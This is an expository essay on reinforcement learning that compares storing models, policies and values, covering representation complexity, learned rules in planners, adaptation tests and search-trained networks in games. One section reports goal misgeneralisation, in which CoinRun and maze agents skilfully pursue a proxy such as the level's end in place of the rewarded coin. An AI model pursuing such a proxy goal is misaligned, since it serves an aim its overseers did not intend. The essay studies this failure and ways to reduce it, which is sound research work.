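*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) uses a row of switches as its introductory example. Each action flips two switches, and the learner earns a reward of 1 whenever all the switches are off. It can reach the reward only if an even number of switches are on, because flipping two at a time never changes whether that number is odd or even. Anyone who knows the value of a state therefore knows whether the number is even.

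Zhu and colleagues measure complexity by the size of a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. They consider shallow circuits, whose longest chain of gates stays the same length however many inputs there are. A shallow circuit of modest size can work out what an action does and whether it earns a reward. But the number of gates it needs to tell an even count from an odd one grows exponentially with the length of the row. A person can easily do this by walking along the row and keeping a tally, though longer rows take more time. The value is hard to compute only for a learner that has to answer in a fixed number of steps.

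This result concerns values, but flipping any two switches that are on is still a simple policy for the switch world. A learner that follows it turns everything off as quickly as possible whenever that can be done, without knowing whether the number of switches that are on is even. In this world, the stored actions that Miller and colleagues propose would be much easier to keep than stored values.

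Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader family of worlds. Feng and Zhong (2023) reply in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that the gap is small, because ordinary neural networks with a fixed number of layers can compute the values in that family. They construct two harder kinds of task.

In one problem, the learner sees a diagram of a logical circuit and evaluates one gate at a time, earning a reward if the final output is 1. A good policy is to evaluate any gate whose inputs are already known. But to know the value at the start, the learner would have to know the output of the whole circuit, and computer scientists generally believe that no method can compute that output quickly for every circuit, even with many processors working in parallel.

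In the other, the learner sees a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables, such as "x or y or not z". It can give up immediately and earn 0.5, or set the variables one by one and earn 1 if the final settings meet every condition and 0 otherwise. Checking the settings is easy, but to decide whether to give up, the learner must know whether any settings would work, and nobody has found a fast way to determine this in every case.

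| World | What actions do | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling numbers | simple | exponentially many straight-line pieces | exponentially many straight-line pieces |
| Switches in pairs | simple | simple | hard for shallow circuits |
| Evaluating a circuit | simple | simple | hard even with parallel processing |
| Meeting a list of conditions | simple | no known fast method | no known fast method |

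Feng and Zhong conclude that a model of the world tends to be easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the values. This favours planning only if the planner can use its model in time. In the last world, the planner may have to try all 2^n combinations of settings, so it can be unable to decide what to do even though its model is easy to store.

A rule can also be simpler than a model of the world. Dong and colleagues note that part of a world may be arbitrarily complicated but have no effect on reward. A rat that tried to predict every flicker of a light above its cage would need a complex model, but its rule for pressing the lever could ignore the light.

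### How often simple worlds have complicated answers

The constructions prove that such worlds exist, but not that learners often meet them. To see whether complicated policies also arise by chance, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds in which at most four straight lines described each action's effect, and calculated the best policy for ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated worlds in which the effects of actions fluctuated more, 68.7% had policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

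They chose one world with a 765-piece policy and trained networks to learn its values. Even a network with 16,384 units and a million attempts did not come close to the best reward. A network of that size can represent 765 pieces, so part of the failure must have come from the difficulty of learning the policy. Adding three steps of search to a network's learned values brought the reward close to the best.

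Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on five simulated robot tasks to predict the robot's next state, its immediate reward and the value of its actions. The errors were consistently largest for values. However, the researchers had to estimate the correct values with another learning program, so some of the error may come from fitting imperfect estimates.

Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic tasks whose best values were too complex for a large neural network, and found none. On several demanding robot tasks, including turning a cube in a simulated hand, ordinary networks matched the best known performance with enough training, and search no longer improved their results. Better performance may still be possible, but these tasks provide no evidence that a good rule was too long to store.

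### Looking ahead and then assuming random play

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 tasks from three sets that researchers commonly use to test learning programs, including 67 tasks based on Atari games and 33 simple grid worlds. They listed every state of every task, up to tens of millions, to calculate the best policy exactly.

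They then considered a learner that values each action as if all its later actions would be random. In 104 of the 155 tasks (67%), always choosing the highest-valued action was the best possible policy. The share was 84% among the 95 tasks that PPO, a widely used learning program, solved within five million steps, and 40% among the other 60.

Random play is useful when even careless behaviour after a good action tends to earn a reward, but it misleads when success depends on a precise sequence of moves. Suppose turning left brings a certain reward of 3, while turning right brings 10 only if the learner then chooses correctly between two options five times in a row. Under random play, turning right is worth 10/32, or about 0.3, so the learner goes left. If the learner instead tries every sequence of five moves, counting the turn as the first, only the last choice is left to chance. The best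 sequence that starts on the right is then worth 10/2 = 5, and the learner correctly turns right.

The effective horizon measures how much of this work a task requires. A simple program tries every sequence of *k* actions and follows each with *m* random continuations. It averages the rewards, takes the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the procedure at the next step. If *A* actions are available and m_k is the smallest number of continuations that gives the program at least an even chance of finding the best policy, the effective horizon is

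H = min over *k* of [ k + log_A m_k ]

Suppose there are three actions, and the program needs 81 continuations if it tries single actions but only three if it tries pairs. Since 81 is 3^4 and 3 is 3^1, single actions give 1 + 4 = 5 and pairs give 2 + 1 = 3. The effective horizon is the smaller sum, 3. For a task that lasts *T* steps, the program needs T²A^H steps of experience, where A is the number of actions and H is the effective horizon. If *T* is 50, that is 67,500 steps. In the worst possible task of that length, where only one exact sequence earns any reward, a learner would need about 10^25 steps.

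Delayed rewards do not necessarily lengthen the effective horizon. If every good move earns a point but the learner receives all its points at the end, it can still find the better first move by playing randomly after each option and comparing the results. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

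The tasks were easier than the full games in some respects. Laidlaw and colleagues cut them to between 10 and 200 steps, left out versions with more than 100 million states, and used only tasks in which chance played no part after the start. A learner can solve such a task by memorising one list of actions. The effective horizon therefore measures how easily a learner can find good actions, not the length of a rule that would also work from other starting points. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out generalisation.

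### Easy choices in a hard game

In the video game Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall onto a grid, and the player tries to clear rows by filling them. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, put the number of states at about 7 × 2^200. Even if a player knew the order of all the pieces in advance, clearing as many rows as possible would be as hard in the worst case as meeting the list of conditions above.

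A short rule can play Tetris well. Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player, chose six features of a placement and adjusted their weights by trial and error. His rule subtracts four points for each hole and one point for each unit of four other features, such as the height at which the piece lands. It adds points for filled squares that disappear with a completed row. The rule cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game. Later programs tuned the weights of a few more features and cleared tens of millions.

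*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016), by Şimşek and colleagues, explains why exact weights often don't matter. One placement "simply dominates" another if it is better on at least one feature and worse on none. A player can then reject the dominated placement knowing only whether more or less of each feature is better. The median number of available placements is 17, and removing the dominated ones reduces it to three.

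Cumulative dominance also uses the features' order of importance. Suppose holes matter more than height, and one placement is a point better on holes but a point worse on height. That placement is better whatever the exact weights, because its gain counts for more than its loss. This test reduces the median number of placements to one, so in at least half of all choices only one placement is left.

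Algorta and Şimşek report simple dominance in backgammon too, and *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics* found both kinds of dominance to be common in 51 natural datasets. Such dominance helps explain why a rule such as take-the-best can match a method that weighs every cue.

Much of the difficulty in Tetris lies in finding the right features. People chose the features in all the successful programs that Algorta and Şimşek reviewed, and as of 2019 no deep-learning program had learned to play well from the raw squares. A placement that dominates another scores better under any rule that uses those features in the expected direction, but it may still be a mistake if the features miss something important.

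### When a rule costs more than it saves

A general rule such as "if the block is clear and the gripper is empty, pick up the block" covers many situations, but it takes longer to use than a single lookup because the learner has to check its conditions first.

In the 1980s, Steven Minton and others studied this cost in PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules to guide its own search. After working on a problem, it explained why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a rule for similar problems. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, warned that rules learned in this way may not be useful, because the time the program spends checking them can exceed the time they save. A rule is worth keeping only if

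average saving per use × share of decisions in which it applies > average cost of checking it

Suppose a planner takes an average of 10 milliseconds per decision and learns three rules.

| Rule | How often it applies | Saving per use | Average saving per decision | Cost of checking | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 5 decisions | 20 ms | 4.0 ms | 0.5 ms | 3.5 ms |
| B | 1 in 50 decisions | 60 ms | 1.2 ms | 2.0 ms | −0.8 ms |
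| C | 1 in 1,000 decisions | 900 ms | 0.9 ms | 1.0 ms | −0.1 ms |

The planner takes 6.5 milliseconds per decision with rule A alone and 7.4 with all three rules. Adding fifty more rules that each save an average of 0.05 milliseconds but take 0.15 to check would raise the time to 12.4 milliseconds, slower than planning with no rules, even if every rule were correct.

Rule C saves the most time when it applies, so a learner that noticed only its successes would probably keep it. PRODIGY instead used practice problems to estimate how much time a rule saved, how often it applied and how long it took to check. It was also selective about what it learned, as Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) describe in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*. But PRODIGY's estimates hold only for the problems the learner usually meets. If rule B began to apply to one decision in 20, it would save an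 average of 3 milliseconds and become worth keeping.

A rule's usefulness also depends on which other rules the learner has. If two rules prevent the same wasted search, the second saves nothing but still takes time to check. Testing each rule alone would then make both look worthwhile.

### A response for every situation

A learner could avoid checking conditions by storing a separate response for every possible situation. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed plans that cover every situation. If someone knocked a block out of a robot's gripper, the robot would find its next action from the new situation without planning again. Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989) that the size of such a plan grows exponentially with the complexity of the robot's world.

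A robot with 20 yes-or-no sensors can distinguish about a million situations. If it has two actions, a table of responses takes one bit per situation, or about a million bits. With 40 sensors, the table takes about 1.1 trillion bits. No code can shorten most of these tables by much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible tables. Fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

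Schoppers defended his proposal in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989). The counting argument applies to an arbitrarily chosen table, but a policy that achieves a goal is rarely arbitrary. A row of 40 switches also has about 1.1 trillion states, yet the rule "flip two that are on" covers all of them. Ginsberg's objection is much harder to answer in a world like the one with the list of conditions, where no such short rule is known.

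A robot can also store responses for only the situations it meets often. If 1,000 situations accounted for 95% of its decisions, a table of 1,000 entries would cover those and the robot could plan for the rest. By Minton's test, the table would be worth keeping if it saved more planning time on the 95% than the robot spent checking it across all decisions.

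## What happens when the situation changes

A robot's table of frequent answers is worth keeping only while those answers remain right. How a change in the world affects a learner depends on what changed and what the learner stored. Planning does not protect a learner from every kind of change.

### Four kinds of change

At the junction from earlier sections, lever A on the left gives pellets worth 10 and lever B on the right gives sugar water worth 8. Suppose a lamp has always hung over lever A, so "turn left" and "turn towards the lamp" have worked equally well. The table shows each learner's first turn after each of four changes.

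| Change | Stored action | Stored value | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pellets become worthless, as the learner discovers in another room | left | left | right | right |
| The levers swap foods, as the learner discovers at the levers | left | left | left | right |
| The learner reaches a junction in a maze it has never seen | no answer, unless it borrows one from a similar junction | no answer, unless it borrows one | no forecast, unless it borrows one | the better turn if its model covers the new maze, otherwise a guess |
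| The lamp moves to lever B and the foods stay where they were | left if it linked the action to the side, right if to the lamp | left if it linked the value to the side, right if to the lamp | left if it linked the forecast to the side, right if to the lamp | left if its goal is pellets, right if its goal is the lamp |

The planner does best in the first two rows because the example gives it correct information. If the levers swapped foods and the planner had not visited them since, it would search its old model and turn left, as the stored rules do, but more slowly.

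The result in the last row depends on the planner's goal. An animal tastes its food, but an artificial planner usually has to learn from experience to predict reward. "Pellets are worth 10" and "whatever is under the lamp is worth 10" predict the same reward on every training trip, so more trips of the same kind cannot show which is right. If the planner has learned the second, then once the lamp has moved, it values the right turn at 9 and takes it. In a large maze, this planner would take the shortest route to the wrong place, whereas a learner that had memorised a list of turns might get lost.

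### Do learned models adapt to a local change?

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) built a version of the first change for artificial learners. Their worlds have two end points far apart, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. Once the learner has trained everywhere, they lower the reward of 4 to 1 and confine the learner to a small area around that end point. Its new training therefore includes the lower reward but nothing from the rest of the world. The researchers then place the learner about halfway between the end points and record where it goes.

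One of these worlds was a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a discount factor of 0.97. Since 0.97^23 is just under half, a learner should at first prefer the reward of 4 unless it is at least 23 steps further away than the reward of 2. After the change, it should prefer the reward of 2 unless that is at least 23 steps further away than the other reward. A change in one corner therefore reverses the best direction almost everywhere.

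Their score, the LoCA regret (for "local change adaptation"), measures how much further training the learner needs:

regret = Σ (1 − f_i) Δ

Here f_i is the fraction of runs in test *i* that reach the better end point in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. A learner that heads the right way from the start scores 0.

A planner that recalculated the value of every square in the grid scored 0 (lower is better), even when the researchers slowed its learning tenfold or added irrelevant details to its input. Q-learning scored about 39,500. A planner with an equally good model that updated only the value of its current square scored about 1,700, so a correct model was not enough unless the planner used it thoroughly.

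Van Seijen and colleagues also tested models that predict several steps at once, assuming that the learner behaves as usual in between.

| Steps predicted at once | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | Regret after the local change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 40,300 | 24,900 |
| 5 | 34,500 | 34,800 |

Longer predictions helped the learner master a single task but made it much worse at adapting, because they assumed it would keep following its old policy. From the middle of the grid, a step towards the second end point followed by the usual behaviour leads back to the first. The model therefore predicts the first end point whichever way the learner steps, so learning that the reward there has fallen gives it no reason to head for the second.

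The successor representation has the same weakness, and the castle game tested whether people have it too. It passes the first test in the table only because the outcome depends on a single turn at the junction.

The best-known program in the study was MuZero, which learns a model and uses it to search a tree of possible moves. It had already achieved leading scores on Atari games. In a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, MuZero's regret was 2,240 at its best setting and about 6,100 at its worst, compared with 7,300 for a model-free learner. MuZero adapted better than the learner that relied on stored values, but worse than a planner should.

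Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, asking only whether a learner comes close to the best possible reward from anywhere in the world after seeing the change locally. Three simple planners did equally well before the change, but only one adapted. The two that failed then earned less than a model-free learner, which shows that a partly updated plan can be worse than an outdated habit. The model-free learner kept going to the first end point and collecting its reward of 1, while the two planners, whose values were partly new and partly old, mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

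Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two programs that learn a neural-network model from images. The programs controlled a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted when a reward fell. When old experience stayed in memory, the programs kept learning from it and overestimated the reduced reward. When the researchers cleared the memory, the programs learned the new reward but lost what they had learned about the rest of the space.

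A simpler learner, a modified version of Dyna, avoided both problems. Dyna updates stored values from imagined steps. The modified version described each state by a few features that distant states did not share, so learning about one place hardly changed its predictions about others. A neural-network version of the same learner failed again. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) addresses the problem with a memory designed to discard old experience only where it conflicts with new experience, and compares it with an ordinary memory in PlaNet and DreamerV2.

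These tests show that learning a model does not guarantee the flexibility that psychologists associate with planning. But they covered only certain programs from 2018 to 2021, and the success of the modified Dyna shows that the failures come from how a learner stores and updates its model.

### Planning that mostly builds a rule

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested where planning mattered in MuZero. MuZero uses search to find better choices for its stored policy to imitate, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions afterwards. The researchers turned on each use of search separately in eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robots. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full program.

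| Where the program searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| When choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| When working out what the policy should imitate | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and when choosing actions after training | 100% |

About four-fifths of the gain over one-step search came from searching during training. The program does this computation once and keeps the result as a policy, which is called amortisation. Searching after training helped a great deal in Go and in one balancing task, but little in most of the others. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough to produce a reasonably good policy, even in Sokoban and Go.

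Planning might still help in unfamiliar situations, where the stored policy has not been trained. Hamrick and colleagues trained the program on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game, then tested it on mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model helped only slightly, and very long searches made performance worse as errors in the model built up. The researchers then replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator of the game. This helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what the program would have earned by training on the new mazes.

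The simulator could not correct the stored values and policy that guided the search. In a new maze, the stored value at the point where the search stops may be wrong. When the researchers used a search that ignored the stored policy and tried every action in turn, performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator, probably because the stored values were inaccurate for actions the program rarely took. A planner that stops its search early therefore needs good stored values as well as a good model and the right goal. Hamrick and colleagues add that if the stored values and policy still work in new settings, it is unclear whether planning is needed there at all.

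### Detours in Manhattan

A network can also learn routes without anyone giving it a map or a search procedure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each network learned to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. One network learned from shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it produced for new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Another learned from routes that wandered at random.

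The researchers then forced the taxi to take detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. The table shows how often the network completed a valid trip.

| Share of turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

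The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If 1% of turns are replaced, roughly a third of trips that long should include at least one replacement. About a third of the trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a trip fail. The random-route network was larger and was trained on more routes. Size alone does not explain its success, because an equally large network trained on slightly varied shortest routes completed no trips once half the turns were replaced.

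Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection alike. Trips that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can continue in exactly the same ways. The random-route network passed this check half the time and the shortest-route network 10% of the time. The map that the researchers drew from the random-route network's trips contained streets that could not exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

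A later study of the random-route network's internal activity partly overturned that conclusion. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a distinct pattern of activity for almost every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network correctly at least 90% of the time. They could also predict which intersection a turn would lead to for 89% of the legal turns they tested. To check that the network used these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with the pattern for another intersection near the destination. The network then chose the turn that was right for the new position in 93% of 200 tests, and it never chose that turn without the replacement.

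Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's position on an accurate map. The network's patterns for more than 4,000 intersections overlap, so when the pattern for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger and favour a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Many such slips are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The worst errors came late in a trip when the taxi was still far from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary trips but 5.4% in the researchers' test on long trips.

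When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position, the share of trips that succeeded despite the most awkward detours rose from 63% to 72%, so losing track of its position explains only part of the network's failures. The earlier conclusion also still fits the network trained on shortest routes, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of the intersections from it. Training on shortest routes seems to have taught that network to answer ordinary questions well without giving it much of a map to rely on.

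In the random-route network, a planner also needs to know where it is. If it is mistaken about its location, it will choose badly even with a correct map and the right destination.

### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the fourth change, which was made in a video game called CoinRun. A character starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Throughout training, the coin was at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

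They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the one that earned it reward. To separate this from simple incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first is that the agent pursues some goal R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

Here η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. The second explanation, p_dev(τ), is calculated in the same way, but for fixed policies that pursue no goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation than under the second. In a test on a small grid, one agent walked to the goal's old position, and the calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was 99.99%. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started from a new place.

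The test describes behaviour, so it cannot show that an agent plans. The CoinRun agent learned with PPO, which trains a policy and a value function but no model of the game. An agent can therefore pursue the wrong goal skilfully by following a stored rule.

This agent's stored policy and stored value even favoured different things. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the policy carried the character through the wall and further right in all 114 cases where it got that far. Neither depended much on the coin. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the value to favour being next to the wall.

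Cues other than position can mislead an agent too. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The researchers might have wanted either, and its training had not distinguished between them. In another game, agents trained where keys were scarce and earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When keys were plentiful, they collected far more than they could use, and only then opened the last chests.

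Varied training can reduce the problem by separating the goal from the features that usually accompany it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere. But in one of Langosco's mazes, the agent kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training. The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the task.

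*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes levels by whether they reveal that an agent has learned a substitute for the true goal. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still opens most of the chests it can, so its mistake hardly shows. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for useless keys. Its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is small on the first kind of level and much larger on the second. A training method that seeks out high regret should therefore give the agent more of the levels that expose its mistake.

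### New games in 2026

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the foundation ARC Prize, show that some trained systems can handle tasks they have never met. The studies from 2020 to 2024 alone might suggest otherwise. The games give no instructions, so a player has to act to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that work out the rules of unknown environments, counts 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize keeps for its own evaluations. A system is much less likely to have practised on the semi-private games.

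*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level a system completes by squaring the system's efficiency relative to a good human player. If the human took 10 actions and the system took 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. A total of 30% could mean that the system finished every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as the human, or that it matched the human on some levels and failed to finish the rest.

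When ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, it reported a best score of about 0.5% among leading models. By 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's model of that name. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in the standard test set-up and 99.9% in another. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

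Astra's two scores differ because the two set-ups let it keep different information from earlier in a game. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already claimed a large gain for an earlier model from the same two features. The standard scores are therefore the best measure of the rise from March to September.

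None of these scores shows whether a system succeeded by planning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as requiring planning, adaptation and the handling of novelty and ambiguity. A player could save actions by using the rules it has discovered to search ahead, or by recognising that a new game resembles a familiar type and applying a stored strategy.

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, which is the kind of model a planner needs. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% in the more generous set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none". Long explicit reasoning before each move was evidently not essential there, though the network may have looked ahead internally.

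The games also mainly test the case in the third row of the table. A high score shows that a system can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but not what it would do if a familiar action led somewhere new or a cue it had relied on no longer coincided with the goal. A modified game could test this by changing one rule halfway through, in a place the player had already passed, and showing the player the change only there. A planner should alter its route from the start of the next attempt.

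### When a learner should distrust its rule

A learner that planned every choice would catch some of these changes but would lose the benefit of rules. A learner that uses rules needs evidence to decide when to check them. Suppose lever A normally delivers pellets on nine trips in ten, but on only one in ten if it is broken, and the learner thinks there is a 1% chance that it is broken. An empty trip is nine times as likely with a broken lever, so each one multiplies the odds that the lever is broken by nine.

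| Empty trips in a row | Probability that the lever is broken |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |

If the lever on the left is broken, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 7.2, so following the old rule would lose 6.3. If inspecting the lever reduces the reward by 0.3, it is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds about 5%. The learner should therefore check after one empty trip, even though the rule is probably still right. It must look at the lever itself, because searching its old model would only return the old answer.

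Waiting for a missing reward is risky when a single mistake is serious, but some changes give earlier evidence. If the pellets become worthless, a learner that stored "left, for pellets" instead of just "left" can recognise that its rule is in doubt. If the levers swap foods, the first unexpected food at either lever shows that any route through that lever needs checking.

When a cue separates from the goal, the learner may get no surprising reward until it has already gone the wrong way. But if every earlier coin was beside the wall, a coin in the middle of a level is surprising even before any reward arrives. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent which kept learning in the changed levels, without any information about reward, went on to pursue the coin. A learner that sees two familiar things apart can at least detect that its goal is ambiguous, though it needs further information to determine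 which one matters.

In the taxi network, a weak signal for the taxi's position might serve as a warning in unfamiliar situations. The signal's median strength was 360 in slips that did no harm, 244 in one group of slips that led to illegal turns, and 171 in the most severe group. A monitor could detect a weak signal and trigger a fresh check of the taxi's position. Beckmann and colleagues supplied the correct position from outside the network, so their experiment does not show that the network could correct the position itself.

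To show that such a warning is useful, an experimenter would have to set the alarm level first, then introduce all four changes along with harmless ones, such as a new wall colour. The warning should come before the first serious mistake, and most of the harmless changes should not trigger it. The experimenter should compare the learner with one that makes the same number of checks at random times. If the two lose equally often, the warning does not show when the rule is likely to fail.

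## Whether trained networks follow rules or plan internally

A network that picks an action in a single pass may be following a stored rule, or it may have learned to look ahead by itself. Its designers may also have used a search program to train it. Board games and puzzles are good for studying both search-based training and learned lookahead, because researchers can switch the search program off and work out the right move independently.

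### Search as a teacher

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, proposed a training method that they call expert iteration. It pairs a fast network with a slow tree search and repeats four steps:

1. The network plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The search looks for a better move in each position than the network would choose.
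3. The network learns to imitate the search.
4. The search uses the improved network to decide which moves to examine first, so the search gets stronger too.

Search finds a good move in one position, but the result doesn't carry over to the next, so the method relies on the network to generalise. Like Dyna, it plans in advance and keeps the results.

Anthony and colleagues trained networks to imitate a search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with stones. The search plays out thousands of simulated games from the current position, gives more simulations to moves that have done well, and picks the move it tried most often. If 6,000 of 10,000 simulations begin with move A, 3,500 with B and 500 with C, a network can learn either to play A or to predict the proportions 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Networks trained in these two ways failed to predict the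 search's choice about equally often (47.0% and 47.7%), but the one that learned proportions played better. It had learned that playing B instead of A is a smaller mistake than playing C. After further training on positions that it reached in its own play, this network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated.

The improved network then guides the search by adding a bonus to each move's score:

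bonus = 100 π(a|s) / [n(s,a) + 1]

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network gives the move, and n(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. For a move with a probability of 0.6, the bonus is 60 at the start, 0.6 after 99 simulations and 0.01 after 5,999. A move's average result in the simulations is at most 1, so the network's preference has the most influence early on, and the simulated results matter more later. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided version. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little, since doubling the number of unguided simulations won only 56% of games.

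*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero, the successor to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, as using the same cycle of improvement. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to store as much of a search program as possible in a network. They took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to evaluate every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. At 50 milliseconds each, they would take one machine about 24 years to compute. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the transformer rates each legal move and picks the best, without searching later moves.

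In fast games against people, the network earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The table compares it with other programs in a tournament. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9% of the available points.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
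| Leela Chess Zero's policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, its teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search added 566 points to Leela's rating and 693 to AlphaZero's, and the copy of Stockfish was rated 412 points below the original. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the network's training data, so it had not simply memorised positions.

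The network's failures show what its stored judgements left out. Stockfish scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network could not distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. Its input was also limited to the current position, so it could not detect that it was about to repeat an earlier one, which can turn a win into a draw.

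Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repeated positions. If the network rated its top five moves above 99%, they had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from search in positions that were already won. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. A chess master who looked at its games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people. But people and programs on Lichess mostly play in separate groups, so their ratings are hard to compare.

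Ruoss and colleagues report that a newer Leela design of similar size outperformed their network with less computation, so their network's remaining gap to Stockfish does not reflect a fixed limit on what a network can store.

### Paying in training or at each move

A designer can use computation to train a better network or to search longer at each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex by training about 200 networks and having them play with searches of different sizes. On a 9-by-9 board, training with ten times as much computation could cut the computation needed to play equally well by a factor of about fifteen. This trade-off held until the search was reduced to a single position, when the network was playing without looking ahead.

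Suppose that training a game-playing program takes 1 million units of computation and each move takes 150. With ten times the training, the program can play equally well using 10 units per move. This saves 140 units per move, so it takes about 64,000 moves to make up for the extra 9 million units of training. A program should therefore train more and search less only if it will play more moves than that.

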